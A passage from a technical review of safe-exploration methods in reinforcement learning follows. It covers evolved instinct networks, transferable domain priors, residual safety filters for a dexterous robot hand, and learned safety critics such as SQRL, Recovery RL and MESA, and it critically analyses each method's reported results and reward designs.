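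The violation counts also cover only exploration, all of which happens before the update. The agent can't sense the goal and always begins with the same weights, so its behaviour in this phase is the same for all four goals, apart from random noise and episodes that end early because the agent happens to hit the goal. The counts therefore show that the starting policy explores safely, but not how safe the agent is after it has adapted to a task.

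The final episode would show this, but the paper is ambiguous about it. Grbic and Risi write that the policy without an instinct could not consistently reach the goals without colliding with hazard zones, and they cite the distance scores as evidence. This suggests that the scores include the −10 penalties from the final episode, although the column heading mentions only distance.

The standard deviation of 10.4 supports the same conclusion. The policy without an instinct had its output halved, so it could move only at half speed. Driving straight to the goal would score about −2.5, and driving straight away from it for 20 steps would score about −28. Distance alone could produce an average of −11.3 and a standard deviation of 10.4 only if most runs scored near one of these extremes. About the same spread would arise much more easily if the agent spent two or three steps in a hazard zone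 in a quarter of the final episodes. If that happened, the meta-trained policy was safe while exploring but less safe once it had adapted, and the case for the instinct network is stronger than the violation counts suggest.

Moving at half speed explains little of the difference in distance scores. On a straight route, it accounts for about 1.4 points of the 7.4-point gap between the two methods. A more likely cause is the conflict between exploring and avoiding hazards. The agent has to move around widely enough to learn from the rewards where the goal is, but without an instinct, nothing corrects a bad random move near a hazard. Evolution could resolve this conflict by limiting exploration, which would leave the update with little to learn from. Grbic and Risi don't report the evolved noise levels, so this is a guess.

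### Two networks that rely on each other

The tests that separated the instinct network from the policy network show that neither is sufficient alone. These tests are the most informative part of the experiment for anyone who wants to use an instinct network as a separate module.

Without its instinct network, the evolved task policy had 8.6 violations. A policy that had evolved alone had 0.03, so evolution can produce a much more cautious policy than this one. It probably didn't do so here because a risky proposal doesn't reduce fitness as long as the instinct network corrects it, so there is no selection against it.

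The task policy also needed the instinct network to reach its goals, since its distance score fell from −3.9 to −8.2 without it. Maps of the instinct network's contribution at generations 1, 100 and 250 help explain why. Grbic and Risi found that this contribution grew over the generations and that, close to the hazard zones, it pointed in a different direction from the surrounding area. The instinct network had evolved to redirect the task policy's moves rather than simply suppress them. If it also pushes the agent where there is no hazard nearby, the task policy has evolved to move with that push, and turning the network off disrupts the agent's route as well as removing its protection.

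Larger random moves may be a simpler explanation for part of the rise in violations. With the instinct network off, the proposed actions presumably reached the environment at full size, including their noise, and that noise would cause more violations even if the policy were otherwise sensible.

The instinct network depended on the task policy too. It prevented 56% of a random policy's violations, but that left far more than the full method had. The evolved task policy without an instinct was about four times safer than the random policy with one. In this experiment, the evolved policy contributed more to safety than the instinct network, the module meant to provide it.

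A rough calculation suggests that the two networks are adapted to each other. The instinct network cut a random policy's violations to 44%, and replacing the random policy with the evolved one cut them to 11%. If the two effects were independent and multiplied, the pair would have had about 3.8 violations. It had 0.05, about 75 times fewer. This doesn't prove that the networks are adapted to each other, because violations don't fall in proportion to noise. As in the example of the robot 10 cm from the drop, halving the noise can make a fall hundreds of times less likely, so two networks that each make the agent more cautious can together prevent more violations than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

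The instinct network by itself prevented a little over half of a random policy's violations. Grbic and Risi interpret the result more favourably, as showing that the instinct network can steer a random policy away from hazards. That is true of most steps, since 33.4 violations in 4,000 steps means the agent was outside the hazard zones more than 99% of the time. But most of the map is harmless, and the random policy was outside the zones 98% of the time even without the instinct, so the useful comparison is between the numbers of violations.

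Grbic and Risi's 2021 explanation, that this instinct had evolved to suit its partner's behaviour, supports the less favourable reading. A cleaner test would pair the instinct network from one of the five evolutionary runs with a competent policy from another run. If violations stayed near 0.05, that would mean the problem with the random policy was its randomness, whereas a sharp rise would mean the instinct network was fitted to one partner. The paper reports no such test.

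The dependence is harmless as long as the instinct network and the task policy are used together and the policy stays close to its evolved starting point. But an agent that keeps learning will move away from that point, and each update can take its policy further from the behaviour that the instinct network evolved with. This experiment stops after the first update, so it is unclear how much protection would remain after a hundred.

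The random policy behind the instinct had a poor distance score of −13.7 after one update. Plain reinforcement learning also scored poorly, at −13.3, so one update was too little for any random policy on this map. The 2020 experiment therefore can't show whether a random policy could learn a task behind an instinct network if it had enough time.

### The same four goals on the same map

The tests used the same four goals as meta-training. The agent had to discover which goal it was facing, but evolution had already selected its starting weights for these four, so the starting policy only had to be one that a single update could push towards any of four known points. The experiment that inspired this one was more demanding in this respect. Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a similar map without hazards and drew the goals at random from a square, so an agent could face a goal it had not seen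 in training.

The hazards did not change either. Grbic and Risi describe a single layout of four zones. Both networks receive the agent's coordinates, so an instinct network could ignore the range-finders and evolve something like a fixed chart, with a push to the left at one position and upwards at another. Such a chart would be useless if the zones moved. An instinct that relied on the range-finders might still work, but the results don't show which of the two evolved. The test shows safe adaptation to familiar goals among familiar hazards, a weaker result than the phrase "new goals" suggests.

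The length of the test is also uncertain. Grbic and Risi report that each agent explored for about 40 trajectories, or 4,000 steps, before its update. But episodes were limited to 20 steps, so 40 trajectories can contain at most 800 steps, and 4,000 steps would take at least 200 trajectories. The numbers fit the MAML experiment, which used 40 trajectories per update and allowed up to 100 steps per episode. Grbic and Risi say they follow Finn and colleagues here, so the figure of 40 was probably carried over from that experiment.

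The distance scores suggest that at least the final episodes had 20 steps. An agent that stayed at the centre for 100 steps would score about −64, and a random policy seems unlikely to have reached −13.3 after a single update. The mismatch doesn't affect the ranking of the methods, provided that they all explored for the same length of time, but it changes the violation rates, because 33.4 violations are 0.8% of 4,000 steps and 4% of 800. If the figure of 4,000 is right, the test also provided more data per update than meta-training, where each update had only 2,000 steps. The code is public under the GitHub account djole, so a rerun could settle these points.

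### The price of the outer loop

Adaptation in the test was quick because most of the optimization had already happened during evolution. Each generation evaluates 480 genomes on four tasks with 2,000 exploration steps each, or 3.84 million steps in all. By generation 250, the last for which Grbic and Risi show a map of the instinct, the total is about 960 million. That is 240,000 times the 4,000 steps of a test run, for a map with four hazards and a two-dimensional action.

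Most of the violations also happen during meta-training, because evolution can only select against entering a hazard zone if some agents enter one. Moving these accidents out of the agent's lifetime is worthwhile if a simulator is available and its hazards resemble the real ones. For a robot on a platform, the simulated drop would have to produce the same distance-sensor readings as the real one, and the simulated wheels would have to grip the same way.

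Grbic and Risi dropped the outer loop in 2021, judging it computationally demanding and unnecessary, and trained the instinct network on a single task instead. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), the final report of the project that had funded the work, kept the name of the evolved method but described the newer procedure.

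## Training a module on one task and reusing it

Instinct-regulated reinforcement learning replaces evolution with ordinary reinforcement learning. Grbic and Risi train one instinct network on one task, in a simulator where accidents do no damage, and then freeze it. The frozen network guards a new, randomly initialised task policy while that policy learns a different task.

### Two phases of pre-training

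Phase 1 trains a policy on a map without hazards. The policy learns to reach goals by driving straight at them, but it does not learn to avoid hazards.

In phase 2, Grbic and Risi freeze this policy, add hazard zones to the map and train a randomly initialised instinct network with PPO. The agent executes a blend of the two networks' actions. The policy's direct routes cross the hazard zones, which gives the instinct network many violations to learn from. The policy also needs to be skilled, because the instinct network has to learn when not to change the policy's actions, and it would struggle to learn that from a policy that made no progress on the task.

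In phase 2 of pre-training, only the instinct network explores with noise, whereas in later use only the new policy does. The instinct network therefore trains on the orderly actions proposed by a trained policy, but later has to handle the erratic actions proposed by a policy that is just starting to learn. It receives each proposed action as an input, but few of its training examples resemble these erratic ones. It could compensate by taking over near every hazard, whatever the policy proposes. The paper maps the instinct network's activity for only one path, where it was high throughout a field of hazards, which is consistent with this strategy.

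Phase 2 ran for 300 epochs of 215 episodes, with 1,000 steps per episode. That is 64.5 million steps, about a fifteenth of the estimate for 250 generations of evolution, though it excludes phase 1. The 2020 agents adapted with a single update after about 4,000 steps, because evolution had prepared their starting weights. In the 2021 tests, each new policy started out random and trained for another 64.5 million steps. The 2021 tasks were also harder, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but without the outer loop the newer method clearly no longer adapts quickly.

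### What the instinct network's reward encourages

In phase 2 the instinct network receives this reward at each step:

$$r_{\text{instinct}} = (1 - hH)\; m\; r\; D$$

Here h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The suppression signal, written s in the blending formula, is m here, so m = 1 leaves the policy in full control. The task reward r is how much closer the agent got to the goal in that step. H and D are constants, which Grbic and Risi set to 100 and 15 after searching over values.

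| Step | m | r | Instinct network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, towards the goal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| In a hazard zone, towards the goal | 1 | 0.01 | −14.85 |
| Any step under the instinct network's full control | 0 | any | 0 |
| Safe, away from the goal | 1 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| In a hazard zone, away from the goal | 1 | −0.01 | +14.85 |

The instinct network receives a small reward whenever it lets the policy move the agent safely towards the goal, and a penalty 99 times as large if the same step is in a hazard zone. It receives no reward while it is in full control, so it gains nothing by interfering where there is no danger.

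The constant H effectively sets a risk threshold. If a step towards the goal has probability p of being in a hazard zone, its expected reward is m r D (1 − pH), which is positive only if p is below 1/H. Ignoring later steps, the instinct network should therefore let the policy's action through only when the chance of a violation is under 1% with H = 100, or under 10% with H = 10. D multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the scale of the rewards but not the balance between safety and progress, although Grbic and Risi describe it as amplifying the contribution of the task reward.

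The last row of the table looks like a mistake. A hazard makes the first factor negative and moving away from the goal makes r negative, so the product is positive. A policy trained to reach the goal seldom moves away from it, but the instinct network can cause such steps itself. Suppose a full-speed step changes the distance by 0.01, the policy proposes full speed ahead, and the instinct network outputs full speed back with m = 0.25. The agent backs up at half speed, so r = −0.005, and the reward is 99 × 0.25 × 0.005 × 15 ≈ 1.86. After two such steps, the instinct network can set m = 0 and drive forward again for zero reward. Repeated inside a hazard zone, this cycle averages about 1.24 per step, compared with 0.15 for driving safely to the goal. This calculation ignores the robot's inertia, but the gap is wide enough that an instinct network maximising the reward as printed should learn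 to stay in the hazard zone.

The trained instinct networks avoided hazards, so either they did not learn this cycle or the experiments used a different formula. The paper introduces r as the reward "for getting closer to the goal", which could mean that r is zero on steps away from the goal. That would close the loophole, but the paper's description of the task gives such steps a negative reward. Pilly reprinted the formula unchanged in 2022. Readers can check djole's public IR2L repository for the version used in the experiments. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper alone would be safer replacing r with max(0, r).

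The factor m also removes the penalty for a step in a hazard zone if the instinct network is in full control at the time. The instinct network is therefore penalized for letting the policy influence the agent's actions in a hazard zone, not for the agent being there. Its only incentive to leave is that it can receive reward again once the agent is outside.

### From Goal to Buttons and Push

Grbic and Risi tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI built for research on safe exploration. The robot is a point that can move forwards or backwards and turn. It receives 16 distance readings around its body for each kind of object, as well as its orientation and the direction of the map's centre. Hazard zones are circles that the robot can cross.

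Pre-training used the Goal task, in which the robot has to reach a cylinder that reappears elsewhere each time. In phase 2 the map had 24 hazard zones in a fixed grid, and the robot started in the gap at the centre. The two test tasks were

- Buttons, in which the robot has to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazard zones, after which another button becomes the correct one; and
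- Push, in which the robot has to cross a grid of 20 hazard zones and then push a box to a target on the other side.

Grbic and Risi changed Safety Gym in two ways that affect transfer. The original robot detects the goal cylinder and the correct button through the same sensors, so a policy trained on Goal would already be able to do Buttons. They separated these sensors so that the new policy has to learn Buttons. They also shortened the range at which the robot detects hazards, so that a map with many hazards wouldn't saturate the readings. Hazards look the same to the robot in all three tasks, and the method depends on this.

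For comparison, Grbic and Risi trained two agents without an instinct network. One started from random weights. The other, the pre-trained baseline, was a single network that had first been trained on the Goal task with hazards, so it had already learned some caution. All three agents lost points for each violation, 1 on Buttons and 10 on Push. Grbic and Risi chose these penalties to suit the two baselines, so the comparison is fair to those agents. But the penalties also trained the policy paired with the instinct network to avoid hazards, so the third agent's low number of violations isn't all due to the instinct network.

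On Buttons, the agents with an instinct network had a median of 608 violations over ten training runs. Each run lasted about 64,500 episodes, so this is roughly one violation every 106 episodes, or 106,000 steps. The pre-trained baseline had far more violations, and the random baseline had many more than that. The scale of the chart that Pilly reproduces goes up to 60,000, presumably to fit the random baseline. On Push, where the chart goes up to 300,000, the agents with an instinct network avoided the hazards almost completely, while both baselines had spikes of violations early in training.

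Even 60,000 violations would be only about one per episode. Grbic and Risi cite the original Safety Gym benchmark, in which unconstrained agents averaged 200 violations per episode on the standard Buttons task and constrained agents averaged 25. Their version of the task seems much less hazardous, so only the comparison with their own baselines is very informative.

The 2020 experiment left open whether an instinct network only memorizes where to push. The Buttons result helps to answer that. The training grid was also fixed in 2021, and the instinct network received information about its position on the map. But memorizing the Goal grid would not help among eight randomly placed hazards, so the network must have learned to rely at least mostly on the hazard sensors.

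This caution reduced reward only slightly. Over 50 evaluation episodes with the penalties left out, the agent with an instinct network scored slightly lower on Buttons than the baselines because it moved more carefully. Grbic and Risi also suggest that it sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked the way to the right button. On Push, its median reward was similar to the baselines', though the pre-trained baseline did better in some episodes. Push is an easy test of this trade-off because the box and its target lie beyond the hazards, so the task and the instinct network no longer conflict once the robot has crossed the grid. The researchers chose this layout because pushing a box around hazards had proved extremely difficult.

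The 608 violations exclude those from phase 2, in which the frozen policy was supposed to drive into hazards, and any by the pre-trained baseline while it learned Goal. As with evolution, excluding them is reasonable if only the pre-training happens in a simulator, but all the tasks here were simulated. The paper doesn't specify whether each of the ten runs had a newly trained instinct network. If they all shared one, the spread between runs shows how much policy training varies by chance, but not how often phase 2 produces a good instinct network.

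### Priors from tasks already solved

An instinct network needs somebody to define what counts as a hazard. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) tried to do without such a definition in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that an action that turned out badly in every task so far, such as driving into a wall, will probably turn out badly in the next task too.

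The method starts from several tasks that the agent has already solved on the same map, each with its own reward. For each task i there is a Q-function, Qᵢ(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. The undesirability of an action is its shortfall from the best action, relative to the value of the best action:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left| \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')} \right|$$

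The method averages w over the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of how closely the tasks agree. This measure is an entropy, scaled to be 1 when w is the same for all tasks and close to 0 when w is much larger for one task than for the others. The method flags the action if the product exceeds a threshold t.

In the main experiment, an agent on a grid lost 1 point for hitting an obstacle and 0.1 for any other move, and gained 1 for reaching its goal. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 5%, and the threshold t was 0.35. Suppose there are four solved tasks and the best action is worth 0.5 in all of them. Hitting an obstacle leaves the agent where it was, so that action is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.525. This gives w = 2.05 in every task, far above the threshold. A step that leads away from two of the goals but towards the other two has w ≈ 0.49 for the first pair and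 0 for the second. The average is 0.24 and the agreement is 0.98, so the method leaves the action alone.

Dividing by the value of the best action causes trouble when that value is close to zero, which happens about nine steps from a goal with these rewards. In the task with that goal, w for hitting a wall is then around 100 instead of 2. The agreement between the tasks drops to nearly zero, so the method would fail to flag a move that is bad in all four tasks.

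For each flagged action, the method recovers the rewards that must have produced the Q-functions. It uses these rewards to train one more Q-function, the prior, with a reward of zero for everything unflagged. The prior can learn from whatever the agent does while working on another task, so it needs no extra interaction with the environment. When the agent explores in a new task, the method uses the prior to evaluate each exploratory action. If the action's value is below the average for that state, then with probability ρ = 0.95 the method replaces it with a random action whose value is at least average.

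Karimpanal and colleagues derived how much this helps. With |A| actions, of which U are unsafe, and a prior that recognises a fraction C of the unsafe ones, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}$$

When one of four actions is unsafe, a perfect prior cuts the agent's chance of choosing it to 5% of what it was without the prior. A prior that misses a fifth of the unsafe actions cuts that chance only to 30%.

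On the grid, agents with a prior from four earlier goals collided less and earned higher returns than the same learning algorithms without one, averaged over ten trials. The prior also helped in 15 trials in a small world where the agent must not step into water. In a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards, it improved both safety and reward, but there were only three trials. A method that used an explicit cost signal was much safer in that task but earned little reward.

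The prior gives weaker protection than an instinct network. It checks only exploratory actions, so it can't stop a dangerous action that the task policy has come to prefer. In the Safety Gym experiment, the probability of using the prior also shrank by 5% after every episode. By episode 100 of 1,000 it was below 1%, so the agent acted almost entirely without the prior from then on. The prior is better described as protection during the earliest part of learning, when the agent is clumsiest. Training the prior also involved accidents, because the agent had to solve the earlier tasks by ordinary trial and error.

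Karimpanal and colleagues also tested the prior on four altered maps. They added or removed obstacles in three, and moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right in the fourth. Starting from the old prior reduced the initial error in learning a new one on the first three maps and slightly increased it on the fourth, as one would expect of a table of grid positions, because every entry near a shifted wall is wrong by two cells. Distance sensors would move with the robot and still detect the wall. The experiment measured the prior's learning error, not collisions, so the number of accidents the old prior would have prevented on the new maps is unknown.

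### A filter for a policy that is already trained

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a safety module around a frozen policy, and it worked on a real robot hand with 16 joints. The hand has to turn and shift an object in its fingers to reach one target pose after another, and it may point in any direction, including straight down. Dropping the object counts as a safety violation. They trained their task policies in simulation, and the policies then worked on the real hand without further training.

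Raising the penalty for drops would mean retraining the policy for every penalty weight tried. Each retraining takes 28 to 30 hours per object, or 42 for a wineglass. Chuang and colleagues instead froze the policy and trained a safety filter over it in about 4 hours. They trained three versions of the main filter for each object and deployed the best, so the full procedure takes about 9 hours if the runs are done one after another, a third or less of the time needed to train a new policy.

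The filter adds a correction δ to the policy's action, and the system clips the sum to the permitted range. This is a different rule from blending, because the filter doesn't scale down what the policy proposes. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 / n}$$

where n = 16 is the number of joints and w is a weight. A step without any correction earns 1. If the filter corrects every joint by 0.2 and w = 0.5, the step earns 1/1.02, or about 0.98. Once the object falls, the episode ends and there is no more reward. The filter therefore does best by preventing drops with the smallest corrections that suffice.

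This reward was deliberately designed so that it can't become negative. An earlier method for humanoid robots, ResSafe, subtracted a penalty for each correction from a fixed reward for staying safe. If such penalties outweigh the reward, failing quickly can be the best strategy because it stops the losses. The new reward also has no term for progress towards the goal, so it avoids the double negative in the 2021 instinct formula.

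A designer can change the weight w after training. Chuang and colleagues drew w at random between 0 and 2 for each training episode and gave it to the filter as an input, so a single network learned the whole range from intervening freely (w = 0) to intervening with great restraint. In the 2021 method, H shapes the instinct network during training, so a designer who wants a more cautious network has to repeat phase 2.

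They tested the filter at w = 0.5 on a knife, a lightbulb, a wineglass and a rubber duck, with 1,200 goals for each combination of policy and filter. One policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and the other had only a wrist-mounted depth camera. The looser tolerance in the table is 2 cm and 23 degrees, and the stricter one is half of each.

| Policy's input | Filter | Drops | Goals reached (loose) | Goals reached (strict) | Goals before first drop, of 50 |
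|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 16 | 95.2% | 75.6% | 31.8 |
| Motion capture | Yes | 4 | 91.5% | 67.2% | 42.9 |
| Wrist camera | No | 88 | 71.8% | 38.3% | 17.8 |
| Wrist camera | Yes | 46 | 66.7% | 31.8% | 26.0 |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand reached 44 fewer goals at the looser tolerance, nearly four for each drop prevented. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the hand is holding. The duck accounted for 29 of the lost goals. With the camera, the hand lost about 1.5 goals per drop prevented. Drops fell from 37 to 6 for the other three objects combined, but only from 51 to 40 for the wineglass. Chuang and colleagues attribute the wineglass result to the camera policy's estimates of the glass's position, which sometimes had large errors that never occurred in simulation.

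In simulation, Chuang and colleagues also compared the residual filter with one that switches to a fallback policy when a safety critic predicts a drop. With the duck, the switching filter reached 79.3% of goals and dropped the object in 8.2% of attempts, compared with 91.3% and 4.5% for the residual filter. Many drops came without warning, when an object that seemed firmly gripped slipped after a tiny change in finger motion. The researchers suggest that the residual filter may do better because it adjusts every action a little, while the switching filter has to predict such a drop in time.

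Each filter works for any goal because it never receives the goal as an input, but it is specific to one object and one policy. That policy has stopped learning, so in this respect the filter resembles an instinct network at the end of phase 2, before it is paired with a new policy. During training, the researchers added noise to the policy's actions to expose the filter to a wider range of proposed actions. Leaving out this noise made no significant difference in simulation, but that test used the same policy, so the noise might still matter for a policy that changes.

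The filter became less useful as the hand's tasks moved further from its training. It still helped with the unfamiliar disturbance of the robot arm swinging the hand around: the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. On unusually difficult target poses, the filter reduced the number of goals reached and made no difference to drops, which were already rare. Chuang and colleagues then used the camera policy for complete tasks, raising w to 1.5 so that the filter would intervene less. Screwing in a lightbulb worked in 3 of 5 trials with the filter and 4 of 5 without it. Picking up a rubber duck and standing it upright worked in 3 of 10 trials with the filter and 7 of 10 without it. There were few trials, and scripted arm movements caused some of the failures, but neither the policy nor the filter had been trained on picking anything up.

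## Learned risk estimates that call in a recovery policy

Instinct networks and residual filters learn directly how to change an action. Switching and masking instead need an estimate of the proposed action's risk, which a safety critic provides. That risk depends partly on what the agent will do afterwards, so a critic trained alongside one policy can be wrong about another. This makes it hard to decide whether to freeze the critic, as Grbic and Risi froze their instinct networks, or to keep training it while the task policy learns.

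### Risk on a three-state platform

Let c be 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. A safety critic Q has to satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the risk of one step to the risk of the next:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and γ is the risk discount. The factor 1 − c stops the calculation at the first violation, so the estimate stays between 0 and 1.

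Suppose the robot's platform has only three states: middle, edge and fallen. From the middle, an outward step leads to the edge, and from the edge it leads over the drop. An inward step always ends in the middle. Let γ = 0.8, and let the policy step outwards 10% of the time. All estimates start at 0 except that of the fallen state, which is 1. Applying the equation repeatedly spreads the risk backwards from the fall:

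1. An outward step from the edge leads to the fallen state, so its risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
2. An outward step from the middle leads to the edge, where the average risk is now 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08. Its own risk is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064.
3. An inward step leads to the middle, where the average risk is now 0.1 × 0.064 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.0064. Its own risk is about 0.005.

Further rounds raise the smaller numbers a little, until they settle at the values under "10% outwards" in the table. The other columns show the same calculation for a reckless policy that steps outwards half the time, once without protection and once with a module that replaces outward steps at the edge with inward ones.

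| Step | 10% outwards | 50% outwards | 50% outwards, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outwards from the edge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outwards from the middle | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Inwards from the edge | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Inwards from the middle | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0 |

A real robot has too many states for a table of risk estimates, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on batches of recorded steps.

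### Why reckless data makes a critic pessimistic

All three columns use the same platform and differ only in the behaviour on it. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic for the careful policy blocks only the step over the drop. The critic for the unprotected reckless policy blocks every action, even an inward step from the middle. That step is harmless in itself, but a policy that walks outwards half the time may well fall soon afterwards.

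Srinivasan and colleagues describe the same problem. If the training data include actions from the random policy used at the start of training, a cautious action can look dangerous because risky actions followed it. This happens when the update takes the next action, a′, from the recorded data. If the algorithm instead draws a′ from the current policy, the old data only determine which states and actions the critic has examples of.

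The critic needs examples of failure, so discarding the reckless data isn't a good solution. Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on the policy's behaviour with the critic's own filter switched on. The last column of the example shows the resulting estimates, which are low for everything except the fatal step, even when the policy is reckless.

In their implementation, however, the researchers drew a′ from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic rated most actions as dangerous and blocked ones that would have earned reward. On the three-state platform, this would give the pessimistic middle column for as long as the policy stayed reckless. The method therefore relies partly on the task policy becoming more careful during pre-training.

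### Pre-training where falls are tolerable

The method is called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The agent first learns an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. It takes actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because it learns the most from these about where the boundary lies. The critic trains on a small store of recent episodes.

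The agent then fine-tunes its policy on a new task, with the critic masking risky actions. The learning objective also penalizes estimated risk, with a weight that adjusts automatically. The SQRL policy starts from what it learned in pre-training, unlike the new policies in the 2021 instinct experiments, which started from random weights.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains:

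- An agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. All the methods learned to perform well, but only SQRL was safe during learning, with a fall rate of 1%.
- A four-legged robot that could run at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without a critic. SQRL also learned faster, because the unprotected robot's performance dropped sharply whenever it tried an unsafe policy.
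- A robot hand that could give a cube a quarter turn had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a critic did better at the task.

At the bridge, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. But the threshold doesn't set the chance of failing in an episode. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a robot with a 4.7% chance of falling at each step would have an estimated risk of 0.099 and pass the test each time. Over a hundred steps, it would have a 99% chance of falling.

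Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy tried during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent meets in the new task. Srinivasan and colleagues don't make these assumptions for their experiments, and the pre-training data are likely to cover a new task poorly.

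Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, measured how much less accurate a critic of this type becomes when conditions change. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe trajectories that the critic flags and the share of safe ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.66 when they changed the camera angle and block positions in a simulated block-pulling task. It fell from 0.70 to 0.58 when they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged cables around a real robot arm plugging in a USB connector. These changes did not alter the task or the definition of a violation.

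Their own critic outputs a distribution over possible risk values, which also indicates how well its training data support each risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. This raised accuracy in the changed conditions to 0.80 for the blocks and 0.74 for the USB connector. During three-hour training sessions on the real arm, the average number of unsafe events was 56 without a protective module, 35 with the SQRL-type critic and 15 with the new one. The final success rates were 71%, 68% and 83%, respectively, so the extra caution did not make the robot worse at its task. However, the new critic missed 43% of the unsafe USB trajectories in the changed conditions.

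### A recovery policy trained on accidents

SQRL can only choose among the actions that the task policy suggests, whereas Recovery RL can switch to its recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues pre-train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded accidents and then update both while the task policy learns. The recordings don't have to show the agent solving the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected accidents by placing the agent at various points and steering it at the nearest obstacle.

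The Recovery RL paper scores each method by the ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to both counts. In six simulated domains, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to move around obstacles, it was three times as high, though with only three runs per method. For a simulated arm pulling a block out from among others, the training data contained 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 would have been enough for good results.

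In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the robot could instead call a human when the critic detects danger. This also means that a better critic can prevent only some of the remaining violations. One of the main test cases in the more recent *SafeExplorer* (2026) is a recovery policy that itself often fails, which the paper describes as the hardest setting for combining safety with reward.

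### Adapting a critic to a changed body

Recovery RL needs accident data from the environment where the robot will work. Luo and colleagues designed MESA (meta-learning for safe adaptation) to need much less of this data. It is meant for robots whose dynamics change, for instance through a worn joint or a weak battery. The forbidden states stay the same, but different actions lead to them. In the instinct experiments, by contrast, the task changed while the robot's body stayed the same.

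MESA has three phases:

1. **Meta-training.** The algorithm applies MAML to the critic, with recorded datasets from several environments in place of tasks. The loss is the critic's squared error in the Bellman equation, and the agent doesn't act in any environment during this phase.

2. **Adaptation.** The critic takes 500 gradient steps on a small dataset from the new environment, or 100 in the navigation domains. The recovery policy, which has no meta-learned starting point, trains on the same dataset.

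3. **Use.** The task policy learns behind the Recovery RL switching rule, while the critic and the recovery policy keep training.

Luo and colleagues expect the critic to be pessimistic at the start of phase 3, which they consider an advantage because it prevents violations until the critic has adjusted to the task policy. They attribute the pessimism to datasets that consist largely of violations, but by their own figures violations make up only 3.5% to 28% of the training data. The three-state example suggests another explanation. Random and half-trained policies collected the data, and such policies often do something dangerous after a safe step.

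MESA was tested in five simulated domains. In the two navigation domains, the same action affected the agent differently in different environments. In the other three, the environments differed in the length of a pole on a cart or in which joint of a running robot had lost power.

| Domain | Training datasets | Steps in each | Steps in test dataset | Violations in test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
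| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cartpole | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The test datasets are 10 to 100 times smaller than a single training dataset. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that must not hit its head on the floor, the test dataset still contains 2,400 violations, all from the new body. The reported violation counts cover only phase 3, so they exclude these. Excluding them is fair if the test data come from logs of past accidents, as Luo and colleagues propose, but if somebody has to collect the data by letting a damaged robot move at random, adaptation is much less safe than the results suggest.

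### Where meta-learning helped

MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance, over five runs per method. The most informative comparison is with multi-task training, which trains an ordinary critic on all the pooled training data and then adapts it to the same test dataset. The difference between the two methods therefore comes from meta-learning rather than additional data.

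In navigation, this difference was small. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safe actions there hardly change with the dynamics, so one critic for all environments is nearly right. On the cartpole, MESA performed about as well as earlier methods. Its advantage was largest for the half-cheetah and the ant with disabled joints. A movement that keeps the robot upright with one joint disabled may tip it over when a different joint is disabled, so an average over the training bodies is a poor starting point for a new one.

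For the half-cheetah, MESA performed almost as well when the test dataset was cut to a quarter of its size (10,000 steps, or ten episodes). At the same rate of violations, that quarter would still contain about 600 of them. Performance declined with an eighth or a sixteenth of the data, because the critic had too few examples to learn what was dangerous for the new body.

Luo and colleagues also tested half-cheetahs whose joints kept 50% to 95% of their power, after meta-training only on completely disabled joints. MESA again had fewer violations than multi-task training and performed the task better. Luo and colleagues present this as a larger change in dynamics. The kind of fault was new, but a joint with most of its power left is arguably closer to a healthy joint than to a disabled one.

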